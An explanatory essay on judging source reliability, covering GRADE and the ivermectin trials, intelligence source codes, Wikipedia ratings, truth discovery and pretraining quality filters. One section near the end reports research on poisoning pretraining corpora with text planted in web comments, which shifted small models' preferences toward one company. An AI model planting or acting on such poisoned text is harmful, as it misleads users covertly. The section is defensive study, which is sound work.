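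GRADE's defenders can fairly reply that it rates evidence as reported, and that whether the evidence is genuine should be checked separately, beforehand. Methodologists are developing checklists for this. But a retraction database would catch only some of the bad trials. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary from BMJ Group, describes retractions as a small, visible part of a much larger problem.

### Ivermectin

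Ivermectin is a cheap, effective drug against parasitic worms. In April 2020 a laboratory study showed that it stopped the Covid virus from replicating, and small trials in patients soon followed. By August 2021 there were at least ten systematic reviews of the drug for Covid-19, according to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* (O'Mathúna, 2022).

Two of these reviews used GRADE but gave the evidence very different grades. Bryant and colleagues pooled 15 randomized trials, estimated that ivermectin cut deaths by 62%, and rated the evidence moderate. Cochrane's reviewers, who searched the literature a month later, rated the evidence on deaths very low. Both are systematic reviews of randomized trials, so they sit on the same level of an evidence pyramid.

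*Evidence on the efficacy of ivermectin for COVID-19* (Popp, Kranke and colleagues, 2022), a letter from the Cochrane team, explains the difference. Only four of Bryant's 15 trials met the team's criteria. They argued that the others mixed different kinds of patients, treatments and comparisons. For moderately ill hospital patients, they had two usable trials, which gave a relative risk of death of 0.60, with an interval from 0.14 to 2.51. That interval is compatible with anything from a large reduction in deaths to more than twice as many. So most of the disagreement arose when the reviewers decided which trials to count, before anyone applied GRADE.

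One of the largest trials reported that ivermectin cut deaths by more than 90%. A master's student in London noticed that parts of the preprint's introduction seemed to come from other texts. The student contacted fraud-detection researchers, who examined the trial's raw data. Some patients were under 18, although the preprint described them all as adults. Some records predated the start of the study, and dozens of entries looked like copies with small changes. The preprint server withdrew the paper in July 2021, though its lead author still defended it. O'Mathúna reports that another review's author had written to the trial's authors with questions about the data and had seen no reason to doubt the study.

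That trial strongly affected the reviews that included it. *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022) separates the trials by quality and reports a relative risk of death of 0.08 for the suspect trial and 0.96 for trials at low risk of bias. The same team had earlier published a favorable meta-analysis, and a blog on the NEJM website describes how the lead author offered to retract it. A later placebo-controlled trial with 3,515 participants found that ivermectin did not reduce hospital admissions, according to *A Comprehensive Review on the Efficacy of Several Pharmacologic Agents*.

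Several favorable reviews included the same trial, so they offered much less independent confirmation than they seemed to. Some scientists proposed in *Nature Medicine* that meta-analyses should exclude any trial whose individual patient data the reviewers can't see, according to the science news service Scimex. A reply, *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), defended the usual practice of using summary data. The stricter rule would probably have caught the ivermectin problem sooner, but it would also exclude the many sound trials that don't share their data.

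Popp and colleagues blame the favorable grade on misuse of GRADE, and I think they are mostly right. But developers would find such misuse hard to spot from the ratings alone. A program that collected ratings would find GRADE ratings of both "moderate" and "very low" for what looked like the same question, and explaining the difference would require comparing the lists of included trials.

### How far trials and observational studies agree

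GRADE normally starts observational studies two levels below randomized trials. That would be a heavy penalty if the two kinds of study usually gave the same answers.

On average, trials and observational studies give similar answers. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) updated Cochrane's review on this question in *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*. They combined 34 reviews that had compared trials with observational studies of the same question. The ratio of the trial estimate to the observational estimate averaged 1.08, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.15. For example, if observational studies found a relative risk of 0.80, trials would find about 0.86. In 23 of the 34 reviews, the two kinds of study agreed on average. Toews and colleagues rated the evidence low under GRADE because most of the reviews had weaknesses and their results varied a lot.

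An average near 1 can hide large errors that cancel out. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared the randomized and non-randomized studies within 346 meta-analyses of drugs, and also found no clear difference on average. But in 130 of the meta-analyses (38%), the two kinds of study led to different statistical conclusions about the drug. Some of that disagreement is noise, since either group of studies may be too small to reach significance. The estimates differed by more than chance would explain in 54 of the 346 (16%).

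The 16% matters more than the average for a reliability weight, because someone asking about a particular drug isn't helped by errors in the opposite direction about other drugs. The studies support some preference for trials, but they don't establish that the gap should be two levels, and they cover only questions that researchers have studied in both ways.

Toews and colleagues conclude that reviewers should consider differences in patients, treatments and outcomes as well as study design. Reeves, Deeks and colleagues (2024) give similar advice in *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects*, a chapter of Cochrane's own handbook. They tell reviewers to look at specific features of a study, such as which parts the researchers planned in advance, instead of its design label. GRADE's defenders can also point out that the low starting grade isn't final.

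### Philosophical objections

Philosophers have questioned whether randomized trials belong at the top of evidence rankings. In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), John Worrall disputed the claim that randomization balances every other cause of the outcome. It does so only on average over many repetitions, and researchers run a given trial once. Patients also differ in many ways, and if 20 unrelated traits each have a 5% chance of being badly unbalanced, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be. Worrall accepted that random assignment stops doctors from steering healthier patients toward one treatment, but thought researchers could prevent this by other means.

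The statistician Stephen Senn's reply in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (2013) seems convincing to me. A trial doesn't need balance on every trait, because what matters is the combined effect of all the traits on the outcome, and a confidence interval already allows for chance differences in that total. Worrall's argument refutes the popular claim that randomization makes two groups identical, but GRADE doesn't depend on that claim.

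Worrall's practical example, ECMO, is harder to answer. ECMO is a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. About 80% of such babies had died under conventional care, and doctors using ECMO reported that about 20% died. In a small randomized trial in 1985, all 11 babies on ECMO survived and the one baby who received conventional care died. Many doctors wanted stronger evidence. In a British trial in the 1990s, 30 of 93 babies in the ECMO group died, compared with 54 of 92 under conventional care. Worrall argued that the earlier evidence had been good enough.

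Under a rigid evidence pyramid, the doctors who waited would have been right to do so. GRADE is more flexible. It can raise observational evidence from low to moderate certainty when the effect is large, and a fall from 80% to 20% is a relative risk of 0.25. Guideline panels can also strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence when lives are at stake. Whether moderate certainty would have been enough to justify skipping the British trial is both an ethical and a statistical question.

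In *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007), Nancy Cartwright accepted that an ideal trial can prove that a treatment worked for the people in it. But she objected that this doesn't show it will work for anyone else, because effects depend on other conditions that may be absent. *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), which she wrote with Jeremy Hardie, describes a program that taught mothers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu about nutrition. A similar program in Bangladesh did little, apparently because men did the shopping there and mothers-in-law often decided who ate what.

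Ivermectin may be a medical example of this. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* covers 12 trials with 3,901 patients and found that the drug's apparent effect on deaths varied with how common the parasitic worm *Strongyloides* was in the region. One likely explanation is that steroids, a standard treatment for severe Covid, can make this worm infection deadly, and ivermectin kills the worm. If so, trials in regions with many infections could be accurate and still mislead a doctor in a region with hardly any. The authors caution that the trials recorded few deaths and gave incomplete data on steroids.

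GRADE addresses Cartwright's objection by letting raters lower the grade for indirectness, but it has no rule for finding out which differences between patients matter. A rater who had never heard of *Strongyloides* would have had no reason to lower the grade. Raters can also disagree often about indirectness. In Hartling and colleagues' bronchiolitis review, the two raters agreed on it only 41% of the time.

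Jacob Stegenga goes further and, in *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014), rejects all evidence hierarchies, including the most sophisticated ones. His book *Medical Nihilism* (2018) argues that medical research methods are malleable. Reviewers choose which trials to include, which outcomes to count and how to judge quality, and reasonable people can choose differently and reach opposite conclusions. The two ivermectin reviews are a good example.

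Stegenga also uses Bayes' theorem to argue that favorable evidence should persuade people less than it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of candidate treatments work. Favorable reviews appear for 90% of the treatments that work and, because methods are malleable, for 30% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 treatments, 360 would have favorable reviews, but only 90 of those would work, or 25%. This result depends heavily on the 30% figure. Nobody knows the real rate, which surely differs between fields. Careful grading is useful to the extent that it lowers that rate.

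Defenders of GRADE concede that it depends on judgment. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* says that every step will always require it, but argues that GRADE's advantage is to open those judgments to scrutiny and debate. The ivermectin dispute supports this, since Popp and colleagues could identify the choices they disagreed with. Mustafa and colleagues' results also favor GRADE, because raters agreed much less when they relied on intuition. But this defense works only for a reader who sees the reasons for a grade, and an engineer who keeps only the word "moderate" from a review discards them.

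Other philosophers think hierarchies undervalue evidence of mechanisms and want to add it. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a cause normally takes both evidence that the outcome varies with the treatment and evidence of a mechanism that could connect them. Knowing the mechanism can help rule out confounding. It can also show where else a result should hold, which is the information Cartwright found missing. Russo, Williamson and several colleagues later proposed that reviewers assess evidence of mechanisms alongside trials.

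Defenders of GRADE usually reply that plausible mechanisms have misled doctors badly. Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those heartbeats, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed the drugs widely. In a later large trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. Defenders can add that GRADE already uses mechanisms where they help, as when laboratory results on omicron made the earlier antibody trials indirect evidence.

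The heart drugs show that a mechanism isn't enough without trials, which is consistent with Russo and Williamson's claim that both are needed. Ivermectin is a good example of what evidence of a mechanism can add. O'Mathúna notes that the laboratory study of April 2020 used doses 50 to 100 times higher than the equivalent of those approved for people. A careful reader could have concluded at the time that the drug was unlikely to stop the virus in patients at normal doses. Many evidence pyramids put laboratory studies at the bottom, so a program that applied such a pyramid would have given this warning much less weight than the randomized trial with the copied entries.

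## Rating publishers and estimating reliability from agreement

A web page that gives the year a museum opened or a footballer's transfer fee has no GRADE rating. To weight such a page by reliability, a developer has to use the publisher's record or check how well the page agrees with other sources. Military intelligence officers have long used both kinds of information and recorded them separately in their notation.

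### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer marks each report with a letter rating the source and a digit rating the information.

| Letter | Source | Digit | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
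| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter reflects how often the source has been right before, and the digit reflects how likely the reported fact is given everything else the officer knows. Officers should choose the two independently, so a trusted informant with an improbable story gets A5, and a known liar whose story others have confirmed gets E1. A single trustworthiness score would have hidden this contrast in the apple cider vinegar trial, which might have been rated A4 because it came from a leading medical publisher but claimed an implausibly large effect.

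The letter F is also useful because it lets an officer record that they know nothing about a source. A training pipeline, however, has to give every website some weight, so an unknown site can end up with the same weight as one known to be mediocre.

In practice, officers rarely separate the two ratings. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an Army field exercise in which fewer than half of the reports were rated. Among those that were, the letter and digit matched (A1, B2, C3 and so on) in 87% of cases, and 74% were B2, so the ratings did little to separate good reports from bad ones. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course chose a different digit from the official answer about half the time, though they did much better with the letters.

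To test how readers interpret the ratings, Samet asked 37 Army captains to imagine two reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp, and to choose the one more likely to be true. One report always had the better letter and the other the better digit. The captains chose the report with the better digit 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. Ten captains treated the letter and digit as independent, as the Army manual required. The other 27 expected a good letter to come with a good digit.

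The captains also converted ratings into probabilities. They largely agreed on the order of the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains, but disagreed about the probabilities. "Fairly reliable" meant a 40% chance of being true to one captain and an 80% chance to another. GRADE's ratings have the same problem. Samet proposed replacing the code with one number, the chance that a report is true given all the evidence, including the source's record. That would remove the vagueness, but a reader could no longer tell whether a low number was due to a bad source or an unlikely story.

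### Lists of rated publishers

Some of the most widely used public ratings of websites come from Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who often argue about whether an article may cite a particular site. Their list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, summarizes how those arguments ended. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) counted the web domains on the English list in March 2023.

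| Category | What it means for editors | Domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it | 184 |
| No consensus | They disagree, or it depends on the context | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it | 178 |
| Deprecated | They should almost never cite it | 125 |
| Blacklisted | Software blocks links to it, usually because of spam | 569 |

The list covers very little of the web. It has 1,193 domains, while D'Ignazi and colleagues found 376,566 domains in the editing histories of articles on just five subjects. Nearly half of the listed domains are on the blacklist, which editors use mainly against people who keep inserting links. A developer who merged the bottom three categories into one "unreliable" label, as D'Ignazi and colleagues did, would mix sites that publish falsehoods with sites that someone promoted too aggressively.

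Editors also rate some outlets by subject or period. According to *Perennial sources list*, Wikipedia's article about the list, Newsweek is marginally reliable for the years after 2013, the New York Post is marginal on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else, and Rolling Stone is generally unreliable on politically sensitive issues. Editors also note on the list that a very good source can be unreliable on technical subjects outside its field, while a social media post can be good enough for routine facts about the person who wrote it. A weight attached to a domain name can't reflect these conditions because it is the same for every subject, period and claim.

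Several organizations rate news sites for the public or for paying customers. NewsGuard's journalists score sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors. Ad Fontes Media has politically mixed panels rate sample articles. Media Bias/Fact Check, a smaller operation, rates outlets for bias and factual accuracy. People dispute who should have the authority to rate news sites, but we can check how far the ratings agree.

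Experts probably agree fairly well on which news outlets are better than others, but there is much less evidence about the rest of the web. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. D'Ignazi and colleagues found only weak agreement between Media Bias/Fact Check and Wikipedia's list, which rates Media Bias/Fact Check as generally unreliable. But Wikipedia's list covers much more than news, and only 272 of its sources had a rating from Media Bias/Fact Check.

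Agreement between raters is also weaker evidence that they are right when one bases its ratings on the other's. The Iffy index, a list of unreliable news sites, is based on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so the two would agree even where Media Bias/Fact Check was wrong.

### Models that learn publisher ratings

Because people have rated so few sites, researchers have trained models to predict ratings for the others. D'Ignazi and colleagues' model uses 52 measures of how Wikipedia editors treat a domain, such as how long links to it stay in an article and whether registered editors are the ones who remove them. It doesn't use the text of any page. On English articles about climate change, it flagged 83% of the domains rated unreliable on the list, and 83% of the domains it flagged had that rating. On a combined measure where 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.80 in English and other large editions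 of Wikipedia and 0.65 in medium-sized ones. Results in the smallest editions varied widely.

The model predicts editors' ratings from editors' behavior, so some of its success could come from editors removing links because they had seen the sites on the list. The team checked this by using only edits from before July 2018, when the list came into use. The predictions became clearly worse but were still informative, so editors had been treating good and bad sources differently before the sources had official ratings.

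One of the model's mistakes shows a problem with giving a whole site one rating. The model classified researchgate.net, where scientists share their papers, as reliable. Wikipedia lists the site as unreliable because nobody checks what users post there, but its editors often link to it for free copies of peer-reviewed papers. Both ratings are reasonable, because the site hosts both reviewed and unreviewed work.

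Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small language model called TrueGL-1B to read a text and give it a reliability score from 0.1 to 1. Each article's training label began as a base score for its publisher, weighted 40% Media Bias/Fact Check, 35% Ad Fontes and 25% NewsGuard. Most base scores were above 0.8, so the team created less reliable texts by damaging copies of the articles. They multiplied the base score by an estimate, obtained from three language models, of how much information survived the damage. Swapping words for their opposites left an estimated 40%, so an article from a publisher rated 0.9 would get a label of 0.36. Adding stray punctuation left 92%, for a label of 0.83.

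TrueGL-1B explained 78% of the variation in these labels for publishers absent from its training data. Much of that variation must come from the damage, though, and scrambled text is easier to detect than a well-written falsehood. Four outside collections of fact-checked claims provide a better test. The model classified 71% to 82% of these claims correctly, 3 to 6 percentage points better than the best comparison system, so it seems to have learned something about content too. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that all articles from one publisher start with the same base score, and that the model may perform poorly on fake scientific literature.

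### Combining several reports

Bayes' rule shows how much a report from a source of known reliability should change a reader's mind. Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, and a source gives the right one with probability r whichever it is. The source reports "yes" with probability r if the answer is yes, and with probability 1 − r if the answer is no. Its report therefore multiplies the odds on "yes" by the ratio of the two:

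new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

If a claim starts at even odds and a source that is right 70% of the time reports that it is true, the report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, which gives a probability of 70%. If a second source of the same reliability independently agrees, its report multiplies the odds by 2.33 again, to 5.44 to 1, or about 84%. But if the second source merely copied the first, it would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so its report multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 70%.

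Many cases lie in between. If the second source is equally likely to have copied or to have worked independently, the probability is about 75%, much closer to the figure for a copy than for an independent report.

Reports are independent evidence if they rest on separate observations rather than repeating a single one, and errors in judging independence grow quickly with the number of reports. Suppose a program treats the 127 media outlets that mentioned the vinegar trial as independent witnesses to the weight loss, and rates each as only 55% reliable. Starting from even odds, it would put the odds that the weight loss was real at more than 100 billion to one, even though all the reports rest on one trial.

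In this rule, the Admiralty code's letter can set r, and its digit can set the old odds if the officer bases it only on other evidence. Officers who pick a digit to match the letter count the source's record twice. Suppose a claim had a 2% chance of being true before a source with 90% reliability reported it. The report raises the odds from 1:49 to 9:49, a probability of about 16%. A system that only rated publishers would treat the claim as 90% likely.

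The rule also provides the ratio that GRADE lacks. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so each source's vote can be weighted by log(r / (1 − r)), where r is its reliability. A source with 90% reliability then gets about 2.6 times the weight of one with 70%, and a source with 50% gets none. However, these votes help decide whether a single claim is true, whereas a training weight applies to a whole document.

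### Estimating reliability from agreement

The rule needs a value of r for each source, and nobody has measured it for most websites. Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate the right answers and the reliability of the sources together. A simple version has three steps:

1. Guess each answer by a vote in which all sources count equally.
2. Estimate each source's reliability from how often it agrees with the guesses.
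3. Vote again with weights based on those estimates, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

In an invented example, five websites report whether each of six museums opened before 1900. A program has only the websites' answers and no answer key.

| Site | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | First estimate of r | Second estimate of r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
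| Ash | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Birch | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Cedar | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Maple | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Oak | no | no | no | yes | no | no | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| *Equal vote* | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | | |
| *Correct answer* | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | | |

The equal vote gets museum 6 wrong, because Cedar, Maple and Oak outnumber Ash and Birch. The program then estimates each site's reliability as (agreements + 1) / (questions + 2). The added numbers keep a site with a perfect score from getting a vote with infinite weight. Ash and Birch agree with five of the six guesses, so each gets an estimate of 6/8, or 0.75. The others agree with four, so each gets 5/8, or 0.625.

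In the second vote, each "yes" on museum 6 multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.25, or 3, so the two together multiply them by 9. Each "no" divides the odds by 0.625/0.375, or 1.67, so the three together divide them by only 4.6. The answer changes to "yes". Ash and Birch now agree with all six answers, while the others agree with three and drop to a reliability of 0.5, which gives them no influence. Another round changes nothing. The program has found all six answers without any outside check, because the weaker sites' mistakes on the other museums gave them lower reliability scores.

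In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google estimated reliability from agreement at the scale of the web. They used software to extract 2.8 billion simple claims, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as a person, "nationality" and a country. The software sometimes misread pages, which would make an accurate page look wrong. Their model therefore estimated separately whether a page stated a claim and whether the claim was true, partly by comparing the results of different extraction programs.

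The trust scores covered 119 million pages and differed a lot from PageRank, Google's measure of how many other pages link to a page and how important those pages are. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

A site could still get a good score by repeating trivial facts on page after page, such as that Hindi films are in Hindi. Much of what matters in medicine is also hard to express as simple facts. "Vinegar reduces weight", for example, leaves out the dose, the patients, the comparison and the size of the effect. Current language models can extract more complicated claims than the software of 2015 could, and some retrieval systems use similar weighted votes, but a program still has to decide when two pages make the same claim.

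### Copies and shared mistakes

Copying can reverse the result of the museum example. Suppose two more websites copy all of Cedar's answers. Cedar and its copies win the equal vote on every museum, with Maple's or Oak's vote where they need it. The program's guesses are then Cedar's answers, and three of the six are wrong. The program gives Cedar and its copies a reliability of 0.875. Ash and Birch, which made no mistakes, get 0.5 and lose all influence. More rounds don't help, because the program now checks every site against Cedar's answers.

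Engineers can try to detect copying from shared errors, an idea that Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava developed in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). Suppose two sites list the year each museum opened, each site is right 80% of the time, and each museum has ten equally plausible wrong years. If the sites work independently, both will give the right year 64% of the time and the same wrong year 0.4% of the time. If one copies the other, those figures are 80% and 20%. A shared wrong answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 50, while a shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.25.

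Detecting copying from shared mistakes works less well for yes-or-no questions, where independent sites often make the same mistake because only one wrong answer exists. It also requires some idea of which answers are wrong, which is what the program is meant to determine. And it can miss the many sites that depend on a common source without copying each other. For the vinegar articles, a more direct solution is to trace each one to the trial it describes and count that trial once.

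Agreement can also mislead when the sources are independent. Suppose Cedar, Maple and Oak, three of the five original websites, are right about the first five museums and wrong only about the sixth, perhaps because its building carries a misleading date. They win the vote on museum 6 and agree with all six of the program's guesses, so they get a reliability of 0.875. Ash and Birch, which are right about all six museums, disagree with one guess and get 0.75. In the next vote, the program gives the wrong answer a probability of about 97%.

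The same can happen when facts change. The many accurate reports from 2021 on antibody drugs for Covid would outweigh a few later pages about omicron. Developers can reduce the problem by measuring reliability on questions with verified answers instead of by agreement among sites. This helps only if sources that are accurate on the verified questions are also accurate on the disputed ones. A newspaper that reports election results accurately, for example, may not be as accurate about clinical trials.

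### Text the publisher did not write

Another weakness of rating whole websites is that many pages contain text by outsiders, such as readers' comments. A newspaper may check its articles carefully and its comments hardly at all, but both would get the same weight because they share a web address.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used an analysis called HALFLIFE to estimate the chance that text planted by an outsider on an ordinary web page would reach a pretraining corpus after developers had collected, extracted and filtered the pages. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages, and estimated that planted text could get through on about 0.13% of all crawled pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the *Olmo 3* corpus.

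Filtering removed most of the pages with comments. But the filters score whole documents, so when a page passes, its comments enter the corpus with it. The team simulated the process instead of posting comments on real websites, and used only one developer's published filters, so the results could be quite different for other developers.

Planted text that gets into the corpus may not affect the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data with traces of planted text that favored one company over a rival. After pretraining, the text had clearly shifted the models' preferences. Later training to follow instructions removed most of the shift in the larger models, though even those had only 1.3 billion parameters.

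Weighting by publisher could make this problem worse. If a developer repeats pages from trusted sites seven times, the model also sees the comments on those pages seven times. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text during extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and flagging text added to a page between crawls. With the comments separated, engineers can give the article its publisher's weight and treat each comment as a report from an unknown source, graded F in the Admiralty code.

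## How quality filters score text and what filtering achieves

Developers mostly use quality filters to choose web text for pretraining. These filters keep or drop each document based on a score from a small classifier. Filtering has clearly raised models' scores on standard tests, but there is much less evidence that it makes models more accurate.

### Scoring by resemblance to a good set

The most common method has four steps:

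1. Developers choose a good set, usually some hundreds of thousands of documents that they would like the model to learn from.
2. They add an equal number of random pages from the raw web and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. They run the classifier on every document in the corpus. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the quality score.
4. They keep the top fraction of documents by score.

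In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a widely used dataset, DCLM-Baseline, this way. Their good set combined written instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier, fastText, used only words and pairs of neighboring words. After some simpler cleaning, the team kept the top 10% of documents, which left 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens.

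Bayes' rule shows what such a classifier measures. Let G be the probability of drawing a given document from the good set and W the probability of drawing it from the raw web. Half of the classifier's training examples come from each, so the probability that the document came from the good set is

score = ½G / (½G + ½W) = G / (G + W)

Dividing the top and bottom by W turns this into R / (R + 1), where R = G / W. The score always rises with R, so an ideal classifier ranks documents by how much more common they are in the good set than on the web, and real classifiers approximate this ranking.

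Suppose that explanations of science make up 2% of the good set and 0.1% of the web, while news reports make up 10% of the good set and 5% of the web. The explanations have a ratio of 20 and a score of about 0.95. The news reports have a ratio of 2 and a score of about 0.67. A developer who keeps only documents with a ratio above 10 will keep the explanations and drop the news, even though news is five times as common in the good set.

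Truth affects this ratio only to the extent that accurate pages use different language from inaccurate ones. If two pages are identical except that one states that vinegar reduces weight and the other states that it doesn't, a classifier based on words and word pairs will give them nearly the same score.

### Scoring for educational value

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes another kind of score, used to build the FineWeb-Edu dataset. The team had a language model, Llama 3 70B, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding up points for separate criteria. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings and ran it on 15 trillion tokens of web text, which took 6,000 hours on high-end processors. Pages that scored 3 or more went into FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cut-off of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens,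 about four times as many.

A change in the web can alter a page's resemblance score but not its educational score, which depends only on the page. If people published many more science explanations, for example, W would rise for such pages and their resemblance score would fall because they would be less distinctive.

An educational score is no closer to a reliability grade. The team told Llama to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it wouldn't favor very technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers. Someone grading evidence might instead rank the report of a trial above a worksheet that simplifies it. The filter also favored pages on education and history over pages on business, law, entertainment and travel. A page that correctly gives a footballer's transfer fee would probably fail, as would many accurate pages about prices, opening hours or court rulings.

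### Gains on benchmarks

Both filters produced large gains for their time. The FineWeb team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, with and without the educational filter. The filter raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects and where guessing would give 25%, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, which has school science questions. Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, most of them from DCLM-Baseline. It scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 percentage points higher than the previous best model with public training data, and used 40% less computation. These scores are low by current standards, but the comparisons between datasets are still informative.

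Li and colleagues also compared several filters by training a small model on the text each one kept. They averaged each model's scores on 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

| Method of choosing pages | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Simple cleaning rules only | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Pages that a language model judged helpful | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers found easy to predict | 29.0 |
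| fastText classifier with the instruction and Reddit good set | 30.2 |

Selecting pages by PageRank, Google's link-based measure, gave worse results than not selecting at all. The choice of examples of good text also mattered a lot. In larger models, the instruction and Reddit examples gave a benchmark score of 41.0, while Wikipedia gave 35.7. Wikipedia is surely more reliable than Reddit on most subjects, so a developer who chose examples by benchmark score would have chosen the less reliable set.

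Being copied may be a better sign of useful text than being linked to. The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all 96 of their web crawls, starting with the newest, which stripped up to 90% of the text from the oldest ones. In one crawl from 2013, the surviving text, which had no copy in a later crawl, contained more advertisements and lists of keywords than the removed text and made worse training data. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, kept only documents with at least seven copies or near-copies and trained on one copy of each. This discarded over 96% of the documents in DCLM-Baseline, but the score on the 22 tests was 45.8, compared with 44.4 for a random sample of the same size, although the MMLU score was slightly worse. Copies can suggest that a page isn't junk, because people kept or reposted it, but they don't confirm its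 claims.

Human ratings of quality have been poor guides to useful training data. Li and colleagues asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to judge whether about 500 documents would be good for training. The filter that agreed best with them, a language model prompted to judge documents, produced a clearly worse model than several fastText filters that agreed with them less. In *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues, 2024), professional linguists rated paragraphs from four web collections in eleven European languages. In the seven languages that all four collections covered, they found acceptable running text in 84% of paragraphs from the two top-rated collections and 79% from CC100. Yet in a test on five languages, models given further training on CC100 did best, and those given further training on one of the two top-rated collections did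 worst.

The second result is hard to interpret because the model that van Noord and colleagues started from had already been trained on CC100. The raters judged usefulness for training in one study and whether text was well formed in the other, rather than truth. Still, a developer can't assume that grades from careful people, including grades of evidence, will improve test scores.

Recent studies, often on languages other than English, have mostly found smaller gains than the early ones. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained one-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens. Their best filter raised average accuracy from 40.2% to 42.4% in Chinese and from 36.4% to 38.6% in Spanish. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages selected French text slightly better than one trained on French.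 This suggests that the classifiers detect very general features shared by high-quality datasets across languages, but the team could not tell whether those features were meaning or just formatting. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports significant gains over random sampling on eight tests in English-language web data, though its comparison with the FineWeb-Edu method was inconclusive.

In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) found a larger effect in German. They trained small models on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the filtered text when there was less than that.

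| German web text | Unique tokens | Passes | Average of six tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent text | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Text rich in information | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational text | 33 billion | 3 | 38.6 |
| Text that passed all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Another team's filter | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The filter in the last row left the fewest tokens, but it gave a worse model than random text. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weak language models that its developers used to rate the examples. Filtering therefore helps only if the ratings behind it are good.

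These experiments all used models that are small by current standards. The leading companies publish little about how they filter, so outsiders can't tell whether the same methods give the same gains in those companies' models.

### Why the best cut-off depends on computation

A strict cut-off leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it, and a model learns less from each repeat. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), a study of models that match images with captions, assumes that a sample's usefulness falls by half after a fixed number of viewings:

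usefulness after k viewings = initial usefulness × (½)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the half-life, the number of viewings it takes for usefulness to halve. As a simplified example, suppose a good sample starts with a usefulness of 1 and has a half-life of four viewings, while a mediocre one starts at 0.3. After seven viewings the good sample is down to 0.297, so the model would then learn slightly more from a mediocre sample it has not seen. A developer with a small compute budget would stop training long before that point and should use only good samples, while one with a large budget should include some mediocre ones.

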